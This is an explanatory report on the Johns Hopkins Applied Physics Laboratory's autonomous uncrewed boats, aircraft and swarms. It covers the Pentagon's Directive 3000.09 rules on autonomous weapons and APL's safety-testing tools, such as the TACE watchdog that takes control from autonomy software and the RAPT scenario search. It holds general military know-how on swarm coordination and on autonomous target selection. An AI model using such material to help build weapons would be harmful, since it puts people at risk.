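# Autonomous Uncrewed Vehicles and Swarms at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory: Experiments, Safety and Pentagon Policy

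## What is APL, and what does the Pentagon require of autonomous weapons?

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) is a research center in Laurel, Maryland, that works mainly for the US government. Among many other things, its engineers build and test uncrewed aircraft, boats and undersea craft. Some of these vehicles are autonomous, meaning that onboard software, rather than a remote pilot, steers them. Some also work as a swarm, a group of vehicles that share information and divide a task among themselves, without a pilot for each. The US military could arm such vehicles, and a Pentagon policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, sets the conditions for doing so.

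APL, a division of Johns Hopkins University, dates from 1942, when the government was mobilizing scientists for World War II. APL's *aboutAPL 25* (2025) lists its business as prototyping, research and development, and analysis. It is a university-affiliated research center, which keeps essential engineering and research skills available to the government. The Navy sponsors five of these centers, including APL, according to the U.S. Navy's *Vice Chief of Naval Operations Visits Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory* (2024). APL describes its staff as "independent trusted technical agents" and lists testing strategic weapons among its core skills.

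That role helps explain why APL usually builds only one or a few of each design and does not sell weapons in quantity. Its sponsors want a working example, measurements and a frank opinion, often about equipment that a private company hopes to sell them. If APL manufactured such equipment itself, it would be judging its competitors. When a prototype succeeds, private companies normally manufacture it. APL also runs its own research programs, so the military may not have ordered a vehicle that APL shows in public.

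### Steering a vehicle and selecting a target

Vehicles can be autonomous to different degrees. The simplest software holds a heading or a depth and steers around obstacles. In a more capable vehicle, the software plans a route to a destination set by an operator and revises it when something is in the way. In a swarm, the software also divides the work among the vehicles. For example, if an operator sends four boats to search a bay, the boats share their positions and the areas they have covered, and each takes a new area. If one breaks down, the others take over its share. The boats do this without anyone steering them and without selecting anything to attack.

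Selecting a target means identifying a particular object, person or group for the use of force, and a machine can do this without having other autonomous abilities, or vice versa. Michael Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed planes designed to fly themselves while a human pilot flying with them oversees any use of force. Israel's Harpy drone, the reverse case, has been able to find and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that this arguably makes it an autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's sense. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the Pentagon's categories depend mainly on the operator's part in selecting and engaging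 targets, and little on technical sophistication.

Still, the two abilities can be close. Software that lets a swarm find, recognize and track a boat already does much of what a weapon must do before it fires.

### Three classes of weapon system

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days, but no new text seems to have appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest available.

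The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" selected by an operator. Its software may still find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the missile to its target. Many fire-and-forget missiles qualify, provided that the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that only the selected target is in the seeker's view when it switches on.

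Once activated, an autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Operator-supervised weapons are a subclass in which an operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. One example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended Navy ships since 1980. According to Horowitz, a sailor normally controls the gun directly and switches it to an automatic mode when more missiles or aircraft are coming in than a person can track.

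Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on whether its operator選selected a "specific target group", a phrase the 2012 directive used but did not define. The 2023 glossary gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example and excludes general classes and types, such as one model of tank. Drones sent to destroy any tank of a given model are therefore autonomous weapons, because the operator has not selected the target, as they would have by sending the drones against a particular formation. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, called this the most significant clarification in the revision. The definition does not settle every case. In an example from Just Security, a swarm is sent against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to seek cover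 by the time it arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one as members of the group the operator chose.

Some weapons also fit both definitions, because a weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets and semi-autonomous if it is intended to be used with an operator selecting them. Just Security reports that the Altius drones made by Anduril, a US arms company, can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to engage. In determining which weapons need extra approval, the 2023 directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous only if none of its modes of operation is intended for autonomous use. That test does not clearly cover a weapon that could select targets itself but that nobody intends to use that way.

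### What every weapon must satisfy

Under the policy's first requirement, which covers all three classes, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version of the directive defines "appropriate". In a 2018 paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called the word flexible because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. Human judgment means involvement in the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. A requirement this flexible would be hard to fail by itself, but the directive's demands on testing, the limits of an engagement and the operator's controls are easier to check.

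Testing starts with verification and validation, which check that engineers built the system as specified and that it does what its users need. Testers must then try the system in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. They must also analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behavior that nobody designed and that appears only when the system operates in a complicated environment. Swarms are an obvious place to look for it, although the word "swarm" does not appear in the directive. If the software changes after the first operational tests, testers must test the new version to confirm that critical safety features still work. For weapons that use AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the autonomy software on new data.

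These duties apply whichever purchasing route the Pentagon uses, but they do not require weapons to work perfectly. Scharre noticed that the 2012 directive required tests to "ensure" that a weapon would function as anticipated, while the 2023 version requires only that they "provide sufficient confidence" that it will. The 2023 glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still accomplishing the mission.

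The second requirement is that a weapon complete its engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) limited only the time, and the department added the limit on area in 2023. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. That seems right, but the directive contains no figures, so a commander who intends a drone to hunt for a day across a whole strait would still be setting a limit.

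The third concerns the interface between operator and machine. It must be easy for trained operators to understand, for instance because it shows clearly which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. It must also give them clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Switching off a function may not stop an engagement already under way, and only the definition of an operator-supervised weapon includes the power to do that.

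### Senior review, its exemptions and the waiver

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from top officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The first review takes place after the early design and risk-reduction work, and the reviewers are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers check whether the weapon meets the requirements already described, whether its design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and whether lawyers have reviewed it. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment or targets change substantially. Two months after the revision, Lauren Kahn (2023) wrote in *Decoding the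 Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that no weapon was known to have gone through the process.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review, though not from the testing rules:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended for autonomous use.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles, or installations with people in them, against attacks that leave little time to react or that arrive in overwhelming numbers. They may select only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people). The Phalanx falls under this heading.
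3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles on operations, again only against materiel.
4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some forms of electronic attack.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023 and is the most relevant one to APL, which builds such vehicles. Under the 2012 rules, Scharre explains, putting a supervised autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vessel required senior approval. The 2023 rules exempt such a weapon from that approval if it defends the vessel, even though nobody may be close enough to shut it down by hand. The exemption for crewed vehicles covers only local defense against urgent or saturation attacks, but the wording for uncrewed vehicles doesn't include that condition.

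The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if any one of the reviewing officials requests it. Unlike the 2012 waiver provision, the 2023 version does not expressly keep the legal review in place, but a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews, and the waiver does not apply to the section on testing. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

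### No "human in the loop" rule

The directive does not require a "human in the loop", a person who approves each use of force as it happens, though many people, including senior defense officials, believe it does. The phrase does not appear in the text, and Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, says the omission was intentional. He wants the military to adopt autonomy faster, so he has an interest in a permissive reading, but the wording supports his reading and the Congressional Research Service agrees with it.

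Horowitz's own example shows how much autonomy the policy allows. A commander authorizes an attack, and a pilot launches a missile into an area where radio links do not work. The missile then searches for a target with image-recognition software and destroys what it identifies, and nobody can overrule it after launch. In Horowitz's view, the commander's authorization and the pilot's launch supply the human judgment. The directive does not explain how such a missile fits with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which it incorporates and which call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that misbehave.

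The 2012 version came closer to requiring a human in the loop for uncrewed vehicles. It said that semi-autonomous weapons on these vehicles had to be designed not to select and engage new targets by themselves if they lost communications. The 2023 version dropped that provision. A weapon intended to select and engage new targets by itself after losing communications would now count as having an autonomous mode, and would need senior review unless another exemption applied.

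The 2012 directive bans no type of weapon but adds a review for some. People often mistake it for a ban. Kahn recalls that Human Rights Watch took it for a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, and that some Pentagon leaders treated it as a barrier to building them.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are. It also excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually, and any autonomous system that is not a weapon. An unarmed swarm that searches a bay and tracks the boats in it needs no approval under the directive, as long as it is not part of a weapon system.

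Armed prototypes are different, because the Department of Defense lists the design, development and testing of autonomous weapons within the directive's scope. Horowitz maintains that nothing in the directive regulates research, prototyping or experiments. That goes a little too far for the directive as a whole, but it is true of senior review, which starts only at formal development, and the definition of "fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments. The directive is addressed to the Pentagon's own organizations, however, and APL belongs to a university. On an armed project, the duties would fall on the military sponsor and reach the laboratory through the sponsor's instructions and contracts.

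## What have APL's autonomous vehicles and swarms been shown to do?

In APL's public experiments, groups of up to ten vehicles have searched areas, patrolled, followed moving objects and shared what they found. Operators assigned the work, and software steered the vehicles. APL has also flown small aircraft close to buildings and built one that takes off from under water. None of the published accounts mentions a live weapon. Almost all of the accounts come from APL or its partners, and the press releases report successes without giving the number of attempts.

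### How a swarm divides its work

APL uses the term "mission-level autonomy" for software that divides an operator's task among several vehicles. *Flight Demonstrations of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarming Concepts* (Bamberger, Watson and colleagues, 2006) describes several ways for vehicles to share a task. In the simplest, each vehicle follows a script and messages its partner when it needs help, but this method does not work well for large groups or very complex missions.

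Vehicles can also agree on a number. Suppose one boat's software starts with a boundary at the 2-kilometer mark of a channel, and another's starts with a boundary at 4 kilometers. Each repeatedly shifts its figure toward the other's, and if both shift at the same rate, they settle on 3 kilometers. A larger group can reach agreement this way even if some vehicles have no direct radio contact with each other, as long as other vehicles link them indirectly.

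For its 2004 and 2011 experiments, APL used potential fields, which don't require the vehicles to agree with one another. Each vehicle's software treats places and objects as if they attracted or repelled the vehicle, adds up these imaginary forces and moves the vehicle accordingly. Bamberger and colleagues expect such a swarm to divide its work less efficiently, at least in theory, than one whose vehicles negotiate, but to react faster and cope with more vehicles.

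For example, two boats can use this method to split the patrol of a channel six squares long. Boat A starts in square 1 and boat B in square 6, and nobody has checked the squares between them for ten minutes. Each square pulls on a boat with a strength equal to the number of minutes since either boat last checked it, divided by its distance from the boat in squares. Once a minute, each boat moves one square toward the side with the stronger total pull. APL's more elaborate search formula also accounts for how well the sensors detect things and how fast an intruder might move.

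| Minute | Boat A's square | Boat B's square | Pull on A from lower squares | Pull on A from higher squares | A's next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 20.8 | up |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1.0 | 16.8 | up |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | down |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 3.0 | 2.3 | down |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 2.9 | up |

Boat B mirrors these moves. At minute 2 boat A turns back because B has just checked the squares ahead, so their pull is now weak. From then on A patrols squares 1 to 3 and B patrols squares 4 to 6, although nobody assigned them these areas. If B breaks down just after minute 2, its squares go unchecked and their pull grows. By minute 6 the pull on A from the higher squares is 8.5 instead of 1.2, so A continues past the middle and reaches square 6 at minute 9.

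In the same example, if the radios fail but both boats still work, each boat responds as if the other had broken down and sets out to cover the whole channel. They meet head-on in the middle during the seventh minute. A swarm therefore needs a way to avoid collisions that does not depend on shared information. In APL's 2004 design, a separate layer of software followed the course calculated from the fields while avoiding collisions.

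The boats in the example need a common record of which squares they have checked. *Organic Persistent Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance* (Scheidt, 2012) calls the entries in such a record "beliefs". They include the positions of friendly forces, objects that a sensor has found, and areas to search. When vehicles come within radio range, they exchange beliefs, the most important first, and if two conflict, the software keeps the more recent. Two vehicles may hold different records, and APL designed the control software to work despite such differences. The software can produce beliefs about the surroundings by itself, but only a person can enter the goals of a mission. An authorized operator can overrule the software at any time, though this presumably requires a working link to the vehicle. A vehicle that loses contact continues with the tasks it already has.

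Scheidt explains that vehicles guided by potential fields have two well-known faults. They can get stuck where the forces cancel out, or swing back and forth. In 2003, APL addressed these faults by letting the fields change over time and having each vehicle generate a field that affects its own movement.

### Early trials, with their breakdowns

APL began flight experiments with cooperating aircraft in 2001. In the first, two aircraft had to find a radio beacon among decoys. The beacon sent two tones and each decoy only one. Each aircraft could detect only one of the tones, so both were needed to identify the beacon. They succeeded, but because equipment was short, only one aircraft actually flew, and a computer on the ground simulated the other.

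APL ran a more ambitious series with the Army Research Laboratory from July to September 2004 at Aberdeen Proving Ground, an Army site in Maryland. Two aircraft and four ground vehicles protected a mock power station and a van standing in for a convoy, among foam-board buildings. Three operators set goals during the scenario without coordinating with one another. When one operator designated the power station for protection, the ground vehicles searched the area and then circled the station while the aircraft patrolled the roads. When the convoy appeared, the aircraft switched to escorting it. The aircraft's coordination software ran on a laptop instead of on board because their autopilots accepted commands only from a ground station.

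During these trials one ground vehicle lost the ability to move and another lost all power. The others finished the mission without new instructions and took only 15 percent longer. This is the best public evidence that an APL swarm can keep working after losing vehicles, because the breakdowns were real and the delay was measured. Bamberger and colleagues also report that the formations were very consistent, while search and tracking quality varied more. They repeated the scenario "many times" but do not say how many.

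In September 2005, APL and the Naval Research Laboratory tried the method on a different problem at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, searching for a simulated cloud of chemical or biological agent. Malfunctions left the team with a single aircraft, so the test showed that the software could direct a search but not that it could divide one among several aircraft.

### Aircraft and mixed groups, 2010 to 2012

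In April 2010 APL took part in the Joint Expeditionary Force Experiment. Funk, Castelli and colleagues describe a convoy-protection exercise at the Nevada Test and Training Range with three small Raven scout aircraft and a Procerus Miracle that stood in for an armed aircraft, all carrying video cameras. The software could divide the search of an area or road network among the aircraft, keep their flight paths apart and maintain radio contact with moving ground stations. After an operator designated the threat and started the simulated engagement, the Miracle carried it out automatically. Meanwhile, at a naval station in Norfolk, Virginia, a second APL prototype combined video feeds to give intelligence analysts a single picture of moving objects. The abstract lists the prototypes' capabilities but gives no measurements of their performance.

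The following year APL began flying its software on aircraft made by Insitu, a Boeing subsidiary. From July 7 to 10, 2011, two of Insitu's ScanEagles and a smaller Unicorn belonging to APL searched rugged country in eastern Oregon. According to Boeing (2011), the aircraft set their own waypoints and mapped the terrain while sending information to teams on the ground. Both the swarm software and the radio network were APL's.

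In September 2011 APL combined ten vehicles and three unattended ground sensors in one experiment, the largest group of its own for which it has published a count. The group included three ScanEagles, three Unicorns, a ground robot built on a Segway, several boats and a small undersea vehicle. Three people played soldiers, two on land and one on the water. Using a handheld device APL designed for the system, users can ask the system to patrol certain roads, search an area or photograph a place, without choosing a vehicle or knowing which ones are nearby. The vehicles looked for boats, land vehicles, people on foot and objects resembling mines. Scheidt reports that the requests used every behavior the system had, but doesn't say how many the vehicles fulfilled or how long they took.

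A test in Oregon in June 2012 used only two ScanEagles and focused on the operator. One person used a laptop and a military radio, instead of the usual ground control station, to connect to the aircraft, give them tasks and receive information from them. Boeing (2012) stresses that this person had limited flight training. That supports the claim that such a system needs fewer skilled pilots, but one operator and two aircraft are a small sample, and Boeing had an interest in the result.

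### The same boats, described in two ways

APL's best-known swarm consisted of six Navy boats that normally serve as practice targets. APL spent a year developing the swarm at its own expense, then ran it at sea in late September 2016 with the Surface Targets Branch of the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division, based in Port Hueneme, California. APL supplied the autonomy hardware and software, and the branch supplied a control system it had refined over 15 years. Operators at a control station could command the boats and change the plan during the run.

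Johns Hopkins APL's press release described the scenario as an uncrewed patrol of a restricted area, "such as a range or marine preserve". The boats searched together, detected and tracked other craft, met at set points, and practiced pursuit and escort. The program manager, Jim Horris, believed this was the first time six autonomous vessels had swarmed at "tactically relevant speeds". He added that the team followed a full safety protocol without extra safety boats, but the release does not describe the protocol.

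Johns Hopkins APL's project page, *Swarming Uncrewed Surface Vehicles*, appears to describe the same demonstration, but in quite a different tone. It says the six boats dealt with "bad-actor engagement and coordinated attack scenarios" and mentions neither patrols nor marine preserves. It also gives a speed of "faster than 40 knots" (74 km/h), while the press release gives a maximum of 35 knots (65 km/h). APL does not explain the difference. The page may refer to another run or to the speed the boats can reach, but the press release is the safer source because it dates from soon after the event.

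Both descriptions of the task could be accurate, because boats that can find a vessel, pursue it and stay in position around it can use much of the same software to escort a friendly ship or close in on a hostile one. A patrol of a marine preserve is easier to present to the public, while the project page is about what the Navy could use. Neither account mentions weapons being fired, and "engagement" may have meant only maneuvering.

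The boats next appeared at a Navy and Marine Corps exercise on getting troops from ship to shore, held at Camp Pendleton, California, from April 19 to 28, 2017. Of the more than 60 vendors there, APL was the only one to show several vehicles collaborating, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Autonomous Swarming Boats Make Great Waves at Navy and Marine Corps Exercise*. Two APL engineers ran three boats from up to seven miles away, using a station that they placed first on a fourth vessel and then on shore. They tested the boats both with an operator taking part in the boats' decisions and with an operator watching the software make them. Horris says in the press release that the exercise's planners commended the team, but the release does not compare the boats' performance under the two arrangements.

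### Under water

Coordination is harder under water because communications there are rarely reliable. In *Multi-vehicle Collaborative Autonomous Control Under Difficult Communications Conditions*, Chalmers proposed using potential fields to coordinate groups of undersea vehicles without a leader whose loss would cripple the group. His slides compare simulated searches with weaker and stronger communications and with faster vehicles. At sea, the 2011 experiment included one undersea vehicle, which worked with aircraft, boats and a ground robot.

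APL's longest published record of undersea trials covers the Navy's Mk 18 family of vehicles, made by the company Hydroid. APL has been their independent tester since 2002. The torpedo-shaped craft search the seabed for mines with sonar. Ervin, Madden and Pollitt (2014), in *Unmanned Underwater Vehicle Independent Test and Evaluation*, report that the larger model, the Kingfish, reached the Navy's Fifth Fleet in the Middle East in July 2012, seven months after the Pentagon approved an accelerated program. Crews plan a mission on a computer and analyze the results afterward.

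The APL team, never more than three people working part-time, insisted that the Navy rewrite any requirement that testers could not measure. One such requirement limited how often the system could mistake harmless objects for mines. This was difficult to test because some ordinary objects looked like mines on early sonar. The testers therefore placed objects that did not look like mines among the practice mines, so that classifying one as a mine was clearly an error. In the formal evaluations, Navy operators, not engineers, planned the missions, ran them and analyzed the data. APL's press releases about its own swarms do not describe comparable testing.

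CRACUNS, which APL unveiled in 2016, is a small aircraft that waits under water and then takes off. It can launch from a fixed position or from an undersea vehicle. Engineers built a light composite airframe to withstand the pressure, sealed the most sensitive electronics in a dry container, and protected the exposed motors with commercial coatings. Johns Hopkins APL's *New UAV Can Launch from Underwater for Aerial Missions* reports that after two months in salt water the motors showed no corrosion and still ran. It does not give the number of launches, and it describes the depth only as "significant". APL suggested that the aircraft was cheap enough to use in large numbers on risky missions, but described no flight by more than one aircraft.

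### Few group experiments since 2020

APL has published little about swarms of its own since 2020. Its main public work with swarming aircraft in that time came through OFFSET, a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) program that aimed to give small infantry units large teams of air and ground robots for use in cities. DARPA (2020) lists APL among the teams that demonstrated component technologies at the Leschi Town experiment. APL's part was a single fixed-wing aircraft, which flew around buildings at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington state in August 2020 and came within about 10 feet of them without crashing, despite the wind. *Johns Hopkins APL Helps DARPA OFFSET Program Take Flight* (Zrebiec, 2021) quotes the project manager, Joseph Moore, as saying that the team had never before tested the aircraft in a physical environment.

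APL flew several such aircraft at the program's final experiment, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Each had a depth camera and software that built a picture of its surroundings and planned maneuvers to avoid obstacles. Johns Hopkins APL reports that an operator could guide an aircraft through very tight spaces at up to 20 miles per hour, and that the aircraft sent information back to the swarm's operator. The experiment involved more than 300 vehicles, but according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021), these belonged to the test fleets of Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN, so the figure doesn't show how many vehicles APL's own software has coordinated.

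In more recent work with the Army Research Laboratory on teams of ground robots, the software represents the terrain as a network of places and routes. It scores each route by its dangers and by where the other robots are, so a route might score better while a teammate keeps watch over it. The software then plans for the whole team at once, whereas with potential fields each vehicle reacts for itself. Johns Hopkins APL's *Coordinating Tactical Teams of Autonomous Machines* (2024) reports simulations and a trial with real robots in Texas that June. Johns Hopkins APL's undated *Advanced Intelligence for Autonomous Tactical Behaviors* describes a demonstration in which a team reached its destination without the opposing side detecting it. Other robots patrolled an area and assessed battle damage "with minimal human intervention". APL does not give the number of robots or define "minimal".

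In a 2024 exercise in San Diego, Navy operators commanded four uncrewed boats using software that APL had developed with Navy centers and companies. The boats avoided hazards and held their positions relative to a moving vessel. Johns Hopkins APL's *Rapidly Fielding Autonomous Systems at Sea* (2024) does not call the boats a swarm or describe them dividing a task. In September 2026, Johns Hopkins APL (2026) announced Sea++, a vessel for testing new maritime technology in realistic conditions.

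### What the announcements leave out

The press releases on the boats do not report how many runs APL attempted or cut short, or how often boats dropped out, came too close to each other, or needed an operator to step in. They also include no comparison, such as with the same six boats following preset routes, to show how much the swarm software helped. According to the 2016 release, the demonstration provided "great insight into the challenges of swarming at high speeds", but the release does not list any of those challenges.

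These omissions do not mean that the trials went badly, since a press release is not expected to give full test results, and the Navy may have seen the full data. But the older technical articles show that such information can be public. For example, outsiders know that two of the six vehicles in the 2004 trials broke down only because an article reported it.

The number of operator interventions, which the press release omits, matters most for judging the boats' autonomy. The same release could describe a day when the software controlled the boats almost entirely, with a single correction from an operator, or a day when an operator corrected them every few minutes, which would be closer to remote control.

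## How does APL try to keep autonomous vehicles predictable and under control?

Before a live test, APL uses simulations to look for situations in which an autonomous vehicle might misbehave. During the test, it can run a watchdog, which is separate software that takes over if the vehicle breaks a set limit. APL has also helped DARPA put AI in control of a fighter jet with safety pilots aboard. Most published trials of APL's own tools involved only one or two vehicles.

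The basic difficulty is the number of situations a vehicle can meet. A mission with 18 variable features, such as the starting time and the positions of obstacles, would have 10<sup>18</sup> versions if each feature could take ten values. A computer simulating a million versions every second would need more than 30,000 years to get through them all. *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015) points out that engineers cannot write down the right response to each version either, because autonomous software works out its response as it goes. Testers have to judge the software by how its actions affect the mission, which depends partly on how everyone else reacts. In a swarm, each vehicle also changes the situation facing the others.

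According to Johns Hopkins APL slides (2018), sponsors often asked the laboratory to "prove" that its software would not break or have a fatal flaw, which pushed APL to rethink how to test autonomous systems in general.

### A watchdog between the software and the autopilot

One result was TACE (Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex, Interactive Environments), which the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center funded. TACE puts a real vehicle on a test range among vehicles that are mostly simulated, so testers can confront it with an enemy or a crowded sky without risking a crash. A test works like this:

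1. The test director sets limits, such as the area the vehicle must stay in, its minimum distance from other real vehicles and its steepest bank angle. The director also chooses what should happen if the vehicle breaks each limit.
2. A ground station generates the simulated vehicles. Software controls some of them and people steer others. The station sends the vehicle under test only those that its sensors might be able to detect.
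3. A computer on board turns this information into imitation sensor readings. The autonomy software reacts to them, and the simulated vehicles react in turn.
4. The watchdog, also on board, compares the vehicle's position and movements with the limits.
5. If the vehicle breaks a limit, the watchdog takes control away from the autonomy software and commands the autopilot itself, for instance to fly to a set point and circle there.
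6. The test director decides whether to resume the test, repeat it or move on. Ground staff can also steer the aircraft remotely.

The watchdog has to keep working when other systems fail. Because it is on board, it can act without a radio link and can treat the loss of the link as a violation. When the link is slow, safety messages go first, so an emergency stop waits for at most one other message to finish. *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) describes a version that runs the watchdog and the autonomy software on separate processors, so that a crash in one cannot disable the other. APL's patent *System for testing of autonomy in complex environments* (Scheidt, 2016) goes further, describing test equipment with its own navigation and radio.

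The watchdog's rules run on software that APL's engineers adapted from NASA spacecraft. Lowman and Van Besien (2017) present ways to formally verify such rules by proving mathematically that they behave as specified. Such proofs are feasible because a watchdog's rules are far simpler than the software it supervises.

### Flight tests of TACE

APL first flew TACE at Aberdeen Proving Ground in 2014 and 2015, on a small Unicorn aircraft. The team designed situations to make the aircraft break its limits, such as by leading it toward a forbidden area or another live vehicle. Scheidt and colleagues report that the watchdog could stop the aircraft from doing things testers had classed as unsafe, and they call this "guaranteed safe testing". The article does not give the number of flights or takeovers, and a short series of flights could not support a guarantee.

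A more demanding series of tests at Edwards Air Force Base in California used ten scenarios of increasing difficulty and a hand-launched aircraft called the Lynx. The scenarios covered lost radio links, excessive maneuvers, forbidden areas and aircraft getting too close to each other. In one, two Lynxes searched together for a simulated ground vehicle. When one found the vehicle and reported its position, the other flew over to join it. Each aircraft was doing what its task called for, but the combination brought them too close together, so the watchdogs ended the tracking and sent them to circle separate points. Lutz and colleagues judged the tests a success, but they too give no figures for how quickly the watchdogs reacted or how close the aircraft came.

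The Navy's Atlantic Test Range wanted a more limited version of TACE. It used TACE's boundary checks in a ground system that advises the operator of an uncrewed aircraft, and the aircraft carries no extra processor.

The Air Force has since run its own tests. *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test* (Thuloweit, 2019) describes three days of flights at Edwards in February 2019. DVIDS, the military's news service, reports a plan to deliberately let an aircraft fly itself out of its safety bounds in a test under Skyborg, an Air Force program to develop autonomous aircraft. This would test the safeguards better than a flight on which nothing goes wrong. Sandboxx's *Complete the mission or follow the rules?* covers a later flight at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where the safeguards worked while the aircraft was flying autonomously. APL is also supplying TACE to Autonomy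 Prime, an Air Force program for trying out new autonomy software quickly, according to APL's *Runtime Safety Assurance for AFWERX Autonomy Prime*.

### How much room a watchdog needs

A takeover is useful only if it comes early enough. If two boats head straight for each other at 35 knots, the maximum speed APL gave for its six-boat swarm, each covers about 18 meters a second. A two-second delay between the violation and the takeover would bring them about 72 meters closer together.

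If the boats must never come within 50 meters of each other, the watchdog has to act while they are still at least 122 meters apart. If each boat's information about the other is a second old, that distance rises to 158 meters, and the boats still need room to slow down or turn. But boats that escort a ship or keep formation have to operate close together, and a watchdog set to 158 meters would keep interrupting them.

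Two boats form one pair to watch, six form 15 and ten form 45. With more boats, it is also harder to choose a safe response, because a boat that turns away from one neighbor may turn toward another. Sending two aircraft to separate points, as at Edwards, is simple, but doing the same with six boats in a narrow channel would take more planning. Neither of the two main papers on TACE reports a test with more than two real autonomous aircraft flying together.

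A watchdog can check its own vehicle's bank angle or position without outside help, but in the published design it gets other vehicles' positions by radio from the ground station. If that link fails, the watchdog can no longer reliably check the distance between vehicles. The developers therefore treat a lost link as a violation and send the vehicle somewhere safe. This works if each vehicle has its own safe place and a clear path to it.

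### Mistakes within the limits

The limits in the published tests restrict where and how a vehicle moves, but none restricts what it may treat as a target. A boat could therefore follow a fishing vessel instead of its intended target without leaving its area or coming too close to anyone.

Testers can use the imitation sensor readings to check how the software responds to a boat it has detected, but they need real objects to check whether a real camera or radar would detect the boat in fog.

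TACE also records what a vehicle did more readily than why it did it. In 2015, APL planned to add a tool for monitoring why the software made its decisions during a test, but in 2018 Lutz and colleagues still listed this kind of testing as a future activity. Without it, testers may see a vehicle behave correctly for a bad reason and have no warning that it will behave differently next time.

### Searching for the scenarios that matter

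Time on a test range is expensive, so testers want to spend it on informative scenarios. APL's Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) looks for these in simulation, at what its developers call performance boundaries, where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in what the vehicle does. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) explains that the tool needs only the scenario and the outcome. It can therefore test a company's software without access to the code.

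For example, the only variable might be an obstacle's position on a line from 0 to 100. If the vehicle completes its mission with the obstacle at 0, 25 or 50 but fails with it at 75 or 100, the boundary must lie between 50 and 75, so the next simulation has the obstacle halfway between them. Four such steps narrow the gap from 25 units to about 1.6, using nine simulations in total. Reaching the same precision with evenly spaced simulations would take 65.

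But the vehicle might also fail when the obstacle is between 10 and 12, and the nine simulations would miss this because the vehicle succeeded at both 0 and 25. RAPT therefore has to balance searching closely where neighboring scenarios had different outcomes with exploring areas it has hardly tried. The 2017 version used a statistical model that estimated the outcome of an untried scenario and the uncertainty of that estimate. A later version instead measures how much the outcomes of the nearest scenarios vary and how far away those scenarios are. After the search, the tool groups scenarios with similar outcomes and picks out pairs that lie close together on opposite sides of a boundary.

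In *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, Mullins (2018) tested the later version on artificial problems whose boundaries he already knew. With two variables, the search needed 500 trials to cover 90 percent of the boundaries, while evenly spread trials needed 1,100. With three variables, the search needed 12,100 and evenly spread trials 26,200. The search took roughly half as many trials in both cases, but adding the third variable meant that either method needed about 24 times as many.

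Mullins then ran about a million simulations with each method on an undersea mission with 18 variables. RAPT found far more of the rarer kinds of boundary, although on average its scenarios were only about 10 percent closer to a boundary than the evenly spread ones. Nobody knew where the true boundaries were, so he could not calculate how many the tool had missed. The same would be true of any real vehicle. All of these tests involved a single vehicle, and adding just the starting positions of five more would add ten variables.

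### From simulation to water

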